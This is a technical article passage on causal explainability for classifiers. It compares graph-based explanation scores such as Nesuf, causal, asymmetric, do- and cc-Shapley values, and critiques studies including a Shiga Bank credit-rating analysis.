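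| Prior knowledge | Possible scores for capital | Possible scores for sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.20 or 0.44 | 0, 0.40 or 0.52 |
| Sink assumption | 0.20 or 0.44 | 0.40 or 0.52 |
| Sink assumption, and sales can't cause capital | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Under the sink assumption, both features certainly affect the rating, and only the size of their effects is uncertain. The analyst can't rule out that both scores are 0 without this assumption, because the rating might cause the features.

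It's best to report the scores together for each graph, because separate ranges for each feature don't show which values belong together. Under the sink assumption, either capital scores 0.20 and sales 0.52, or capital scores 0.44 and sales 0.40. Someone who saw only the two ranges might combine 0.44 with 0.52, which is the no-graph default but isn't supported by either graph.

The number of graphs in an equivalence class can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the analyst rarely has to list them all. A method called IDA lists only the possible sets of parents of the feature X and adjusts for each set. If three of X's lines are undirected, each of those three neighbors is either a parent or a child of X, so there are at most eight possible sets, regardless of how many graphs are in the class. The data exclude some of these sets, such as those that would make X a collider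 between two variables that aren't neighbors.

A single piece of background knowledge can determine the direction of every edge. Fang and colleagues give the example of the undirected graph smoking – bronchitis – dyspnea (shortness of breath). Three directed graphs are consistent with it, and the effect of smoking on bronchitis is not the same in all of them. If we know that smoking can cause dyspnea, only smoking → bronchitis → dyspnea remains.

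More generally, they cite a result that a partially directed graph determines the total effect of X on the target if and only if every path that could carry an effect from X to the target starts with a directed arrow. They prove that the rule also holds when the background knowledge includes statements that arrows can't express, like the one about A and B. Such statements never make an undetermined effect determined, but they can shorten the list of its possible values.

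Averaging a score over the graphs can give a value that is wrong under all of them. For example, a feature that scores 0 under one graph and 0.36 under another has an average of 0.18. Li and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their work on advice for refused applicants. They count the graphs under which a plan succeeds rather than averaging the classifier's output, because in an average a large success under one graph could make up for failures under others.

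How much agreement to require is a matter of judgment. Li and colleagues built an extreme example with 20 variables, one of which has a line to each of the others. The data fit 20 graphs, each with a different variable as the starting point of all the arrows, and applicants could change only one variable. All 100 applicants received a plan when it had to work under 60% of the graphs, but 95 received one at 80% and 38 at 90%.

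Some recent explanation methods use a single learned graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) runs PC and weights each feature's SHAP value by the strength of its paths to the target. In the chain-or-fork example, capital has such a path in the chain but not in the fork, so its weight would depend on how the software treats an undirected line. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) argues for causal discovery because SHAP values and partial dependence plots don't show which of two features causes the other. This criticism is fair, but PC often can't determine the direction either.

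Other work leaves finding the causal graph to the user. The method that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) builds on requires a full causal graph. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes the arrows as prior knowledge and learns only the equations from data. Martin and Haufe also assume a known graph, and say that obtaining a valid one is usually difficult and often requires experts.

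### Asking experts only about the edges that matter

Experts' time is expensive, and many undirected lines don't affect the score in question. Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin (2024), in *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge*, worked out which ones do. (A CPDAG is a graph that represents an equivalence class, with an arrow wherever all members of the class agree on the direction and an undirected line elsewhere.)

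Their procedure for the effect of X on the target is:

1. Remove all arrows that leave X. If no route of lines and forward arrows still leads from X to the target, the known parents of X are a valid adjustment set and the analyst needs no expert.
2. Otherwise, consider only the undirected lines in the part of the graph that undirected lines connect to X. Hadj Ali and colleagues prove that directions elsewhere can't help.
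3. Ask an expert about one of these lines, work out which other directions follow from the answer, and return to step 1.

In the example with capital – sales → rating, the analyst can score sales without asking anything, because removing the arrow from sales to the rating leaves no route between them. For capital, the route through sales remains, so the analyst has to ask whether capital raises sales or sales raise capital. That one answer is enough to determine capital's score.

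In larger graphs, one answer to a question can reveal more than another. One of the paper's graphs has undirected lines connecting X to V₁ and V₃. If V₁ causes X, then X must cause V₃, since otherwise X would be a collider that the data would have revealed. If X causes V₁, the direction of the line between X and V₃ remains unknown. The algorithm therefore ranks questions by the largest number of further questions each could lead to, and the expert can pick an easier one if the top question is too hard.

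Hadj Ali and colleagues tested this on random graphs with 10 to 100 variables, using only cases where the effect was initially undetermined. Two or three answers were enough on average. Even at 100 variables, the part of the graph around X had only about five undirected lines on average. However, they assumed the algorithm had found the correct equivalence class. With real data, an expert might give correct answers about a graph that already contains wrong arrows.

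### When hidden causes are possible

All six algorithms in Takahashi and colleagues' experiment assume that there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe similarly assume that the noise terms are uncorrelated, which they say is typically an oversimplification. Such assumptions are least plausible when the explanation uses human-interpretable features in place of the classifier's inputs, because an annotator can easily leave out something that matters.

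Sani and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They run FCI on a classifier's predictions and interpretable features, using only the sink assumption as prior knowledge. FCI starts like PC, by removing lines between independent variables, but its rules for directing the remaining lines allow for hidden common causes.

FCI can draw several kinds of edge between a feature and the prediction:

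| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | the feature affects the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| feature ↔ prediction | they share a hidden cause, and neither affects the other |
| feature o→ prediction | the feature may affect the prediction, or they may only share a hidden cause |

The circle in the last row means that FCI couldn't determine that end of the edge. In the earlier simulation with shapes, the edge between rectangles and the prediction was two-headed. An analyst who saw it would know that some important feature was missing.

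The method was also applied to two sets of real images. One had 3,538 photographs of birds in nine groups, along with 26 attributes such as wing shape and throat color. A neural network classified the birds with 87% accuracy. The other had 239 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, along with seven findings from radiologists' reports. The network classified the X-rays with 75% accuracy.

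One wrong independence test can affect many arrows, so FCI was run on 50 random resamples of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data to count how often each feature came out as a cause or possible cause. For the birds, the most stable features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For the X-rays, they were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

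The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. Sani and colleagues chose the healthy comparison images from reports with no findings, so none of those images had any of the seven findings. Any finding common among pneumonia patients was therefore bound to be associated with pneumonia, and so with the output of a reasonably accurate classifier. FCI may have picked those three mainly because they occur often. Sani and colleagues point out that the true graph is not known in either application.

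An analyst can sometimes check an arrow into a classifier's prediction by experiment. Sani and colleagues mention a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's image service labeled "gun." When someone recolored the skin to light beige, the label changed to "monocular." This crude intervention suggested an effect of skin color without any causal discovery. But the analyst must be able to produce a realistic altered image, and with X-rays would also have to change everything that the altered finding affects.

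FCI shows which features may matter but not how much. Where it can't exclude a hidden cause, the range of possible scores may be wide. In the earlier example, where capital raises sales and the owner's business sense may raise both, capital's score could be anything from 0.12 to 0.52. Sani and colleagues suggest adding domain knowledge when it is available. For instance, if two features are known not to cause each other, any correlation between them must come from something else.

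## Shapley values under different causal graphs

In the running example, 40% of the 1,000 rated companies have a high rating, compared with 70% of those with large capital and high sales. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, split this 0.30 gap among the features. The earlier scores change one feature at a time, so their sum has no particular meaning. If capital raises sales, for example, the interventional contrasts are 0.44 for capital and 0.40 for sales, and neither is a share of the gap.

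The calculation starts from the average prediction and sets the features to the values of the case in question, one after another. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes. That change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all orderings:

φᵢ = average over orderings of [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of features that come before feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when the features in S take their values from the case.

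Suppose capital raises sales. Setting capital to large lifts the expected share of high ratings from 40% to 62%, because sales rise too, and setting sales to high then lifts it to 70%. In the other order, setting sales to high lifts the share from 40% to 60%, and setting capital to large then lifts it to 70%. Capital's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, 0.22 and 0.10, which is 0.16. The value for sales is the average of 0.08 and 0.20, which is 0.14. The two values add up to 0.30, the total rise from 40% to 70%.

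A classifier needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to decide what happens to the features outside S. The causal assumption enters here:

| Shapley values | Distribution of the left-out features | Sales, once capital is large | v(capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(rest) | as among all companies | 0.50 |
| Conditional | P(rest \| x_S) | as among companies with large capital | 0.62 |
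| Causal | P(rest \| do(x_S)) | as if every company had large capital | 0.62 or 0.50, depending on the graph |

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are the right ones for a program's inputs. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that none of the three distributions is best in general, because each suits a different question.

### Two features and four graphs

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on the model f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, which does not depend on x₁. Both features average 0, and the expected value of X₂ when X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. If α = 0.5 and β = 2, the average prediction is 0 and the prediction for a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 is 2.

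Once X₂ has its value, the prediction is 2 whatever X₁ is, so only v(X₁) is in doubt:

- If setting X₁ leaves X₂ at its average, v(X₁) is 0. X₁ gets nothing in either ordering, and the attribution is (0, 2).
- If setting X₁ moves X₂ to 0.5 on average, v(X₁) is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The ordering with X₁ first gives (1, 1) and the other gives (0, 2), so the average is (0.5, 1.5).
- If the analyst uses only the ordering with X₁ first, the attribution is (1, 1).

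Four graphs can produce the same correlation between the features. In the chain, X₁ could be the season and X₂ the temperature in a model of bicycle rentals. In the fork, X₂ is the season and X₁ the temperature in a model of hotel occupancy. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the other two graphs with obesity and sleep apnea, which may share a hidden genetic cause or may make each other worse. The graph in which they make each other worse contains a cycle, unlike the graphs in earlier sections.

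| Shapley values | Chain X₁ → X₂ | Fork X₁ ← X₂ | Hidden common cause | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |

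Marginal and conditional values are the same for every graph. Conditional values give X₁ credit in the fork and under a hidden common cause, even though changing X₁ would have no effect. The asymmetric versions use only orderings in which causes come before their effects. Asymmetric conditional values give X₁ no credit in the fork, but still wrongly give it credit under a hidden common cause.

Rozenfeld argues that conditional values average over both directions of the arrow. In the table, this holds for asymmetric values, where (1, 1) for the chain and (0, 2) for the fork average to the conditional values, (0.5, 1.5). It does not hold for ordinary causal values, which average to (0.25, 1.75) over the chain and the fork.

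Causal Shapley values only partly explain a feature's total effect, although Heskes and colleagues say that they explain it. In the chain, raising X₁ from its average to 1 has a total effect of 1 on the prediction, but its causal Shapley value is 0.5. This is because X₂ is already fixed in half of the orderings, so X₁ cannot affect the prediction through it. Similarly, carbohydrates in the breakfast example have no total effect on the log-odds of diabetes, but Martin and Haufe found that carbohydrates have negative causal Shapley values for large breakfasts. The negative part comes from the ordering in which glucose is already fixed.

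Heskes and colleagues also tried the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model on the date, the season and four weather variables, and compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. As in their simpler example, marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season. Causal values gave credit to both temperature and season, and the explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal values because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. But they didn't test this preference on users, and there is no true attribution to check the values against.

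### When a partial ordering is enough

Causal Shapley values don't require a complete graph. The analyst can sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, like the tiers in the section on the sink assumption. For the bicycle data, the order was the date trend, then the season, then all the weather variables. For each group of two or more features, the analyst also has to specify whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another.

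Theorem 1 in Heskes and colleagues then gives the distribution of the left-out features. To simulate it, go through the groups in causal order:

1. For every earlier group, take the values the analyst has set and the values already drawn for the rest.
2. If a hidden common cause links the features in the present group, draw its left-out features given only the earlier groups.
3. If they influence one another, draw them given the earlier groups and also the features set within the present group.

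Setting a later feature never changes an earlier one. Setting a feature changes others in its own group only if they influence one another.

Marginal and conditional values are the two extreme cases of causal values, and both arise when all features are in one group. If the analyst attributes the features' correlations to a hidden common cause, step 2 uses none of the values the analyst has set, so causal values equal marginal ones. If the features influence one another, step 3 is ordinary conditioning, so causal values equal conditional ones. When all correlations within groups come from mutual influence, asymmetric causal values equal asymmetric conditional ones.

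So an analyst who uses marginal or conditional values has in effect chosen a graph.

The theorem allows hidden common causes within a group but not between groups. If the owner's business sense affects both capital in an earlier group and sales in a later one, the formula treats the whole correlation between capital and sales as an effect of capital.

There also seems to be a mistake in the printed algorithm. For a group with a hidden common cause, the pseudocode draws the left-out features independently, although Theorem 1 keeps them correlated. This makes no difference in a linear model. But suppose two binary features are always equal and the classifier outputs 1 only when they differ. It always outputs 0 on real data, but with independent draws its average output would be one half if both values are equally common.

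Estimating the distributions is a separate problem. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features are jointly Gaussian, which is a poor fit for a feature such as industry type.

### Asymmetric values and arrows of zero strength

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values as a simpler way to use causal knowledge. The analyst drops every feature ordering in which an effect comes before its cause, and uses ordinary conditioning with the rest. The values still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but root causes get more credit. Heskes and colleagues think this may suit chains of events with a clear order in time, because people often blame the first cause.

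The disadvantage is that an arrow can change the scores even if the effect it represents is zero. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1 (the XOR function) has an average output of 1/2 when the features are independent coin flips. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing both determines the output. For a case with output 1, the first feature in the ordering therefore gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. Averaging over both orderings gives each feature 1/4.

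If we add an arrow from X₁ to X₂ without changing the data, only the ordering with X₁ first remains, and the asymmetric values change to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each because setting X₁ still doesn't change X₂.

Interventional contrasts could show from the data that such an arrow had no effect, but asymmetric values cannot. This problem arises only when features interact. In the linear example, every method gives (0, 2) when α is 0.

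*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a middle ground between using all orderings and ruling some out. The user supplies a graph that excludes some orderings and a weight for each feature. Features with higher weights are more likely to come late. In the XOR example without an arrow, weights of 1 for X₁ and 3 for X₂ put X₂ last with probability 3/4, which gives 0.125 to X₁ and 0.375 to X₂. As the weight of X₂ grows, the values approach 0 and 1/2, the same as with the arrow.

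Lee and colleagues suggest varying one weight at a time to see which scores are unstable. This could show how much the scores depend on an order the graph doesn't specify, but not how a wrong arrow affects them, because changing the weights doesn't delete or reverse any arrows.

### Do-Shapley values: scoring the real-world label

Causal Shapley values explain the classifier's prediction. Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and others introduced in 2022, use the same interventions but score the real-world label:

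v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)].

The hospital example, with a vaccine and a classifier that uses only the symptom, shows the difference. These are the values for an unvaccinated patient who has the symptom:

| Shapley values | Target | No vaccine | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | prediction | 0.105 | 0.345 |
| Do-Shapley | label | 0.30 | 0 |

The first row adds up to 0.45 (1 − 0.55), because the classifier predicts "ill" for this patient and for 55% of all patients. The second row adds up to 0.30, because 80% of patients would be ill if nobody got the vaccine, compared with 50% now. The symptom has a score of zero because it doesn't affect the disease.

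A causal Shapley value can be large for a feature that is only an effect of the label. Urbaniak and colleagues consider a chain X → M → Y in which a model predicts X from M and Y. M receives all the attribution, about 0.36, although it is an effect of X.

As Martin and Haufe point out, Jung and colleagues required the label to come last in the causal order. This sink assumption excludes the hospital example. Álvaro Parafita and colleagues dropped the requirement in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. They prove that a feature that isn't an ancestor of the label always gets a score of 0, so the analyst can remove these features beforehand. But the analyst has to know which features they are. If the graph shows the symptom as a cause of the disease, the method will give the symptom credit.

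The larger obstacle was that the original approach needed a separate adjustment formula, and models to estimate it, for each set S. With 20 features there are about a million such sets. Parafita and colleagues instead fit one structural causal model to the data and use it to simulate every intervention. The fitted equations don't have to be the true ones, because if the graph and the observed distribution determine an effect, any model with the correct graph and observed distribution gives the correct effect.

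On 30 simulated data sets with known true values, flexible neural models came close to those values, a linear model did worse, and marginal Shapley values were clearly different.

Many of the sets are also redundant. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v(A, B) equals v(B). In simulations with up to 20 features, an algorithm that looks for such redundancies ran about ten times as fast as evaluating every set, and twice as fast as only storing earlier results. With 100 features, however, the time to explain one case fell only from 26 minutes to 21.

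*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to calculate the values exactly. Its algorithm finds all feature sets that lead to different interventions and evaluates each once. In a chain of 20 features, only the feature closest to the label among those intervened on matters, so the algorithm needs 21 evaluations instead of about a million.

Witter and colleagues learned graphs from 156 real data sets to see how much this saves in practice. The number of distinct sets was often far below the maximum. When the algorithm could evaluate all of them, its error fell to the computer's rounding error. General-purpose estimators still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations.

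These figures measure accuracy against the learned graphs, which served as the truth in the experiment. They don't show how close the values are to real effects, and Witter and colleagues leave sensitivity to a wrong graph for future work.

The all-parents assumption makes Nesuf easier to estimate, but it removes this reduction in the computation needed for exact Shapley values. If every feature has its own arrow into the target, no feature can make another redundant, so the algorithm has to evaluate all million sets. Every feature normally has such an arrow when the target is a classifier's prediction and the features are its inputs.

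Do-Shapley values explain the expected outcome rather than the observed one. In the earlier example, where sales are three times capital plus noise, a company with capital of 10 million yen has expected sales of 30 million yen but actual sales of 32 million. Parafita and colleagues prove that if the noise is additive and no hidden cause affects the target, the 2 million yen difference is the Shapley value of the noise.

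### cc-Shapley values: relevance without spurious associations

In the hospital example, do-Shapley values give the symptom 0, but a doctor needs the symptom to recognize the disease. Conventional Shapley values for the label, which condition on all features, credit the symptom, but they also credit features such as the carbohydrates in the breakfast example.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values (for "causal context") are a compromise. They observe the feature they score and intervene on the others:

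I(Xⱼ in context S) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The cc-Shapley value is the usual average of this difference over the sets S. An intervention on S cuts the arrows into S, so holding a collider fixed this way can't create an association. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature has a cc-Shapley value of 0 if the graph has no open path between it and the label.

For the unvaccinated patient with the symptom, the calculation goes like this:

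- Without context, the symptom raises the probability of disease from 50% to 82%. With the vaccine set to "no," it raises it from 80% to 95%. The average increase is 0.23.
- Being unvaccinated raises the probability from 50% to 80%, both without context and after an intervention on the symptom. The average is 0.30.

These add up to 0.53, although the probability of disease given both facts is only 0.45 above average. cc-Shapley values need not add up to this difference, because they treat the scored feature differently from its context. They also don't measure what would happen if someone changed the feature.

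Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear models with eight features and non-Gaussian noise. They estimated how strongly one feature on its own predicts the label, then repeated the estimate with a second feature observed and with that second feature set by intervention. Where the second feature acted almost only as a collider, observing it often changed the estimate greatly, while setting it left the estimate nearly unchanged.

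In a simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise blood sugar. Under conventional Shapley values, a high body mass index appeared to make diabetes less likely. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

Using real data from a study of proteins in cells, Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others and used a published causal graph. High levels of the protein P38 often got negative conventional Shapley values, and the conventional values for another protein, PKC, were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values agreed better with each protein's simple association with PKA. The method should produce this agreement if the graph is right, but a simple association can come from a common cause, so the agreement isn't evidence that either protein affects PKA.

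### Dividing a prediction or changing a decision

For the rated companies, causal Shapley values and interventional contrasts respond to the graph in similar ways. The Shapley values are for a company with large capital and high sales, and the contrasts equal Nesuf if the classifier is monotone:

| Graph | Shapley, capital | Shapley, sales | Contrast, capital | Contrast, sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
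| Sales → capital | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Capital → sales | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values always add up to 0.30, so they can show how much each feature contributed to this company's prediction. Nesuf can't, because it counts an effect through sales once for capital and again for sales. Shapley values also work for numerical outputs without a threshold, and they don't need monotonicity. In the XOR example, the monotone formula for Nesuf gives both features 0 because each one helps as often as it harms, but their Shapley values are 1/4 or −1/4 in every case.

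But a Shapley value doesn't show what to change. It compares a case with the average, so in a linear model a feature at its average gets a marginal value of 0, however strongly the prediction depends on it. A company with average capital might get a better rating by raising its capital, and only a score computed for a specific new value can show this. Nesuf also has a clear meaning as a share of the population.

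Watson tries to bring the two kinds of explanation closer by changing the comparison group. A refused applicant could ask for Shapley values relative to approved applicants of similar age and income, rather than to everyone. This helps answer "why was I refused when they weren't?" but doesn't give the probability that a particular change would reverse the decision.

Nesuf also requires less causal knowledge when the analyst cares about only one feature. Witter and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values can be estimated without further assumptions only if the effect of setting each feature alone can also be estimated that way. In the earlier case where capital raises sales and hidden business sense raises both, the analyst can estimate the contrast for sales from the data alone but not the effect of capital, and so cannot estimate either feature's do-Shapley value.

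### Shapley values from a wrong graph

The fact that the Shapley values add up to the correct total is not evidence that the causal graph is right. In the table above, reversing the arrow between capital and sales moves 0.09 from one feature to the other, but the sum stays at 0.30.

Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, but they supply the correct graph in their simulations. Martin and Haufe's linear experiment comes closer to testing this sensitivity, because they learned each graph with DirectLiNGAM instead of supplying it. However, the data met all of that algorithm's assumptions, and they had 30,000 records per model.

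The most direct recent test of wrong graphs is in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which presents a related method that assigns credit along causal paths and isn't based on Shapley values. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 features, the paper removes, adds or reverses arrows, changing a number equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of the true ones, and compares the resulting ranking of root causes with the ranking by true effects. Removing or reversing arrows made the ranking worse, while adding false ones did little harm. The same pattern held for interventional contrasts. Causal Shapley values should share it, since an estimated effect along a false arrow can be zero, but asymmetric values should not, as the XOR example shows.

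Methods that use the graph to set scores to zero are more sensitive to errors in the graph. *Causal SHAP*, for example, gives a score of 0 to any feature with no path to the target, so one missing or reversed arrow can give an important feature a score of 0.

When the graph is uncertain, the analyst can report a range of Shapley values, as with the contrasts. If there are only a few features, the analyst can repeat the calculation under each graph, as in the table above. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) proposes an optimization method that bounds a causal effect over all graphs compatible with what the analyst knows, but the method wasn't designed for Shapley values.

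Putting two features in the same group of a partial ordering does not replace this. If an analyst groups capital with sales because they don't know which one affects the other, capital's Shapley value is 0.10 assuming a hidden common cause and 0.13 assuming mutual influence. Both values are too low if capital raises sales (0.16) and too high if sales raise capital (0.07).

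## Checking the scores on real data

An analyst can compare an estimated score with the true one in simulated data, but not in a bank's data, because nobody knows how the customers' ratings would change if their capital or industry were different. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless scored a classifier of credit ratings from Shiga Bank. As far as they knew, they were the first to compute such scores for real data using a graph learned by causal discovery.

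### Credit ratings at Shiga Bank

The data cover 14,018 anonymized business customers. The bank had rated each of them after analyzing its financial statements. Takahashi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They merged the rating grades into two, high and low.
2. They chose five features: industry type, capital stock, number of employees, most recent annual sales, and total liabilities and equity (the total of the balance sheet).
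3. They sorted each of the four numerical features into ten bins with equal numbers of companies, because the distributions were highly skewed. With bins of equal width, a few giant companies would have left almost everyone else in the lowest bin.
4. They trained a random forest to predict the rating. They expected it to be accurate enough, but give no accuracy figure.
5. They assumed that industry type affects the other four features and that none of these affects industry type. They used DirectLiNGAM to find the arrows among the other four.
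6. They drew an arrow from every feature to the rating and computed the scores for the forest's predictions.

The last step uses the all-parents assumption, but the paper labels it there with the label it otherwise uses for the sink assumption. The two labels were the other way around in the first version, from February 2024, and Takahashi and colleagues probably missed this mention when they swapped them in April.

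| Arrows | Source | Consequence for the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Industry → each other feature | assumed | no adjustment for industry's score, and adjustment for industry in the other scores |
| Capital → total liabilities and equity | DirectLiNGAM | adjust the total's score for capital |
| Capital → sales, total liabilities and equity → sales | DirectLiNGAM | adjust the score of sales for both |
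| Each feature → rating | assumed | almost none |

Industry type had the highest Nesuf score. Takahashi and colleagues explain that industry type affects all the other features and that capital affects sales and the balance sheet total. They say sales and the number of employees matter less because they affect no other feature. Without a graph, the scores were smaller. Capital's score was much smaller, which they say contradicts domain knowledge.

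But capital's effect through sales can't explain why its score was higher with the graph. The raw comparison P(o | x) doesn't hold sales fixed, so it includes that effect too. What the graph changes for capital is that the analyst now adjusts for industry. This can raise the score if industries with a lot of capital tend to get worse ratings. Suppose the bank has equally many hotels and consultancies, and these shares of them have a high rating:

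| | Large capital | Small capital |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels (80% have large capital) | 50% | 20% |
| Consultancies (20% have large capital) | 80% | 50% |

Large capital adds 30 percentage points in both industries, so the adjusted contrast is 0.30. The raw contrast is only 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, because most companies with large capital are hotels. Shiga Bank could look for this pattern by comparing capital and ratings across industries. If it isn't there, capital's higher score may be mostly noise from industries with few companies.

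Industry type has no causes in the graph, so its score should be the same with and without the graph. Takahashi and colleagues say that the scores were smaller without a graph and don't make an exception for industry type. If the two scores for industry type do differ, there is a mistake in the calculation.

### Why agreement with domain knowledge proves little

Takahashi and colleagues support their results by noting that people who know about business find them sensible. But industry ranks first partly because of the causal graph they assumed. They drew all the arrows out of industry and none into it, so its score includes every difference in ratings between industries. Capital may influence the choice of industry, since someone with little money can open a café but not a steel mill. In that case, the analyst would have to adjust industry's score for capital, which would probably lower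 it.

Using the largest Nesuf as the global score also favors industry. If one industry had only five companies, all rated high, and another had only five, all rated low, industry would get a score of 1.

The learned arrows are not much better supported. Capital stock is part of total liabilities and equity by definition, so naturally an arrow from one to the other looks right. The arrow from capital to sales is plausible, but so is the reverse, since successful companies find it easier to raise capital. If an expert would have accepted either direction, their approval isn't evidence for the one the algorithm found.

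The binning is another reason for doubt. Takahashi and colleagues treated the bin numbers from 1 to 10 as continuous values. Suppose the bins for capital and sales have a correlation of 0.8. A linear regression then predicts sales in bin 9.1 for companies in the top bin for capital. Their actual sales can be at most 0.9 bins above the prediction but far below it. For companies in the bottom bin, the reverse is true. The residuals therefore depend on capital. If we regress capital on sales, they depend on sales for the same reason. DirectLiNGAM looks for the direction in which the residuals are independent, but here they are independent in neither. It would be better to run it on the logarithms of the original amounts and use the bins only for the scores.

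### Tests where the true scores were known

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on 10,000 records with six attributes, which they generated from structural equations that follow a causal graph for the German credit dataset. They trained a model to predict a credit score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a positive outcome. Because they knew the equations, they could compute the true explanation scores.

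The estimated scores were close to the true ones. Age and sex affected the credit score only through savings and the status of the checking account. LEWIS detected this influence, while SHAP gave both features scores close to 0. As the number of records grew, the estimated Nesuf for account status varied less and approached the true value. For 1,000 refused applicants, LEWIS also searched for the lowest-cost action to recommend with a Suf of at least 0.9, and every action it found met both conditions.

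To test the scores when monotonicity fails, Galhotra and colleagues changed the equations so that a higher age sometimes made a positive decision less likely. They measured the violation as the share of people with a positive decision at the lower value who would lose it at the higher value. When this share was below 0.25, the estimated scores were within 5% of the true ones, and the ranking of the features stayed correct.

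But 0.25 is not a safe limit in general. Without confounding, the monotone formula underestimates Nesuf by exactly the share of all people who would lose a positive decision because of the increase. If 18% of people have a positive decision at the lower value and a quarter of them would lose it, the error is 4.5 percentage points. It rises to 15 points if 60% have a positive decision and the same fraction would lose it.

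In all these tests, LEWIS had the correct graph, so they support only the formulas and the way LEWIS estimates them.

Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so Galhotra and colleagues could only compare LEWIS with other methods. On American census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, SHAP ranked age higher than LEWIS did. They attribute this to age's correlation with marital status and occupation. But people marry and get better jobs as they get older, so part of that correlation is presumably an effect of age, and a score for total effects should count it. The two methods also measure different things, so both rankings could be correct.

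### A checking procedure

The analyst can check some scores with the classifier itself. In the Shiga Bank graph, sales affect no other feature. If that is right, the analyst can compute P(o | do(x)) as in a partial dependence plot, by setting sales to the same bin in every record and rerunning the forest. If the score estimated from the records is clearly different, the adjustment has failed or some cells have too few records, and the analyst should use the result from the forest.

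For features that affect others, the analyst has to try different graphs, but only the scored feature's parents matter. If industry comes first and the rating last, the other four features can form 543 graphs. Each feature has only eight possible sets of parents among the other three, so 32 calculations per pair of values cover all the graphs. If a score drops to about zero under some graphs, or the ranking changes, the analyst should find out which arrow is responsible and ask an expert about it, or look for dates that settle its direction. If neither helps, the report should give the whole range of scores.

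When there are too many graphs to list, *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* searches for the smallest and largest effect. The paper tests this method on data about home visits to children with low birth weight. It runs the PC algorithm on ten reorderings of the variables and treats an arrow as certain only if it appears every time. The estimated effect on test scores was between 2.4 and 7.2. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effect was known to be 4.7.

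Uncertainty about a single arrow can make a large difference. In a partly simulated loan problem, Li and colleagues considered four graphs, which differed in the arrows between education and income and between loan amount and duration. When applicants couldn't change their savings directly, 200 out of 1,000 got a plan that passed under every graph. That number fell to 19 when the arrow between income and savings could also point either way.

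Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, combine this check with resampling. They draw new samples from the data, learn graphs from each one, and calculate under every graph how many decisions would change if a protected attribute were different. The following results are for simulated data with one such attribute and two other features:

| What the algorithm was told | Negative decisions that would become positive | 95% interval |
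|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0% to 68% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 60% | 50% to 71% |
| The attribute has no arrow into the first feature | 0.3% | 0% to 5% |

An auditor who saw only the last row would confidently conclude that the classifier was fair. But a narrow interval means that the graphs give similar scores, possibly because the analyst has ruled out the correct graph, so it's worth repeating the calculation without each uncertain prohibition.

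Missing and reversed arrows in the causal graph usually do more harm than superfluous ones. In a test on simulated gene data, *Causal Integrated Gradients* also found that errors did little harm when they affected only genes without a causal role. The arrows most worth testing first are therefore those into the scored feature and those between it and the features that matter most to the classifier.

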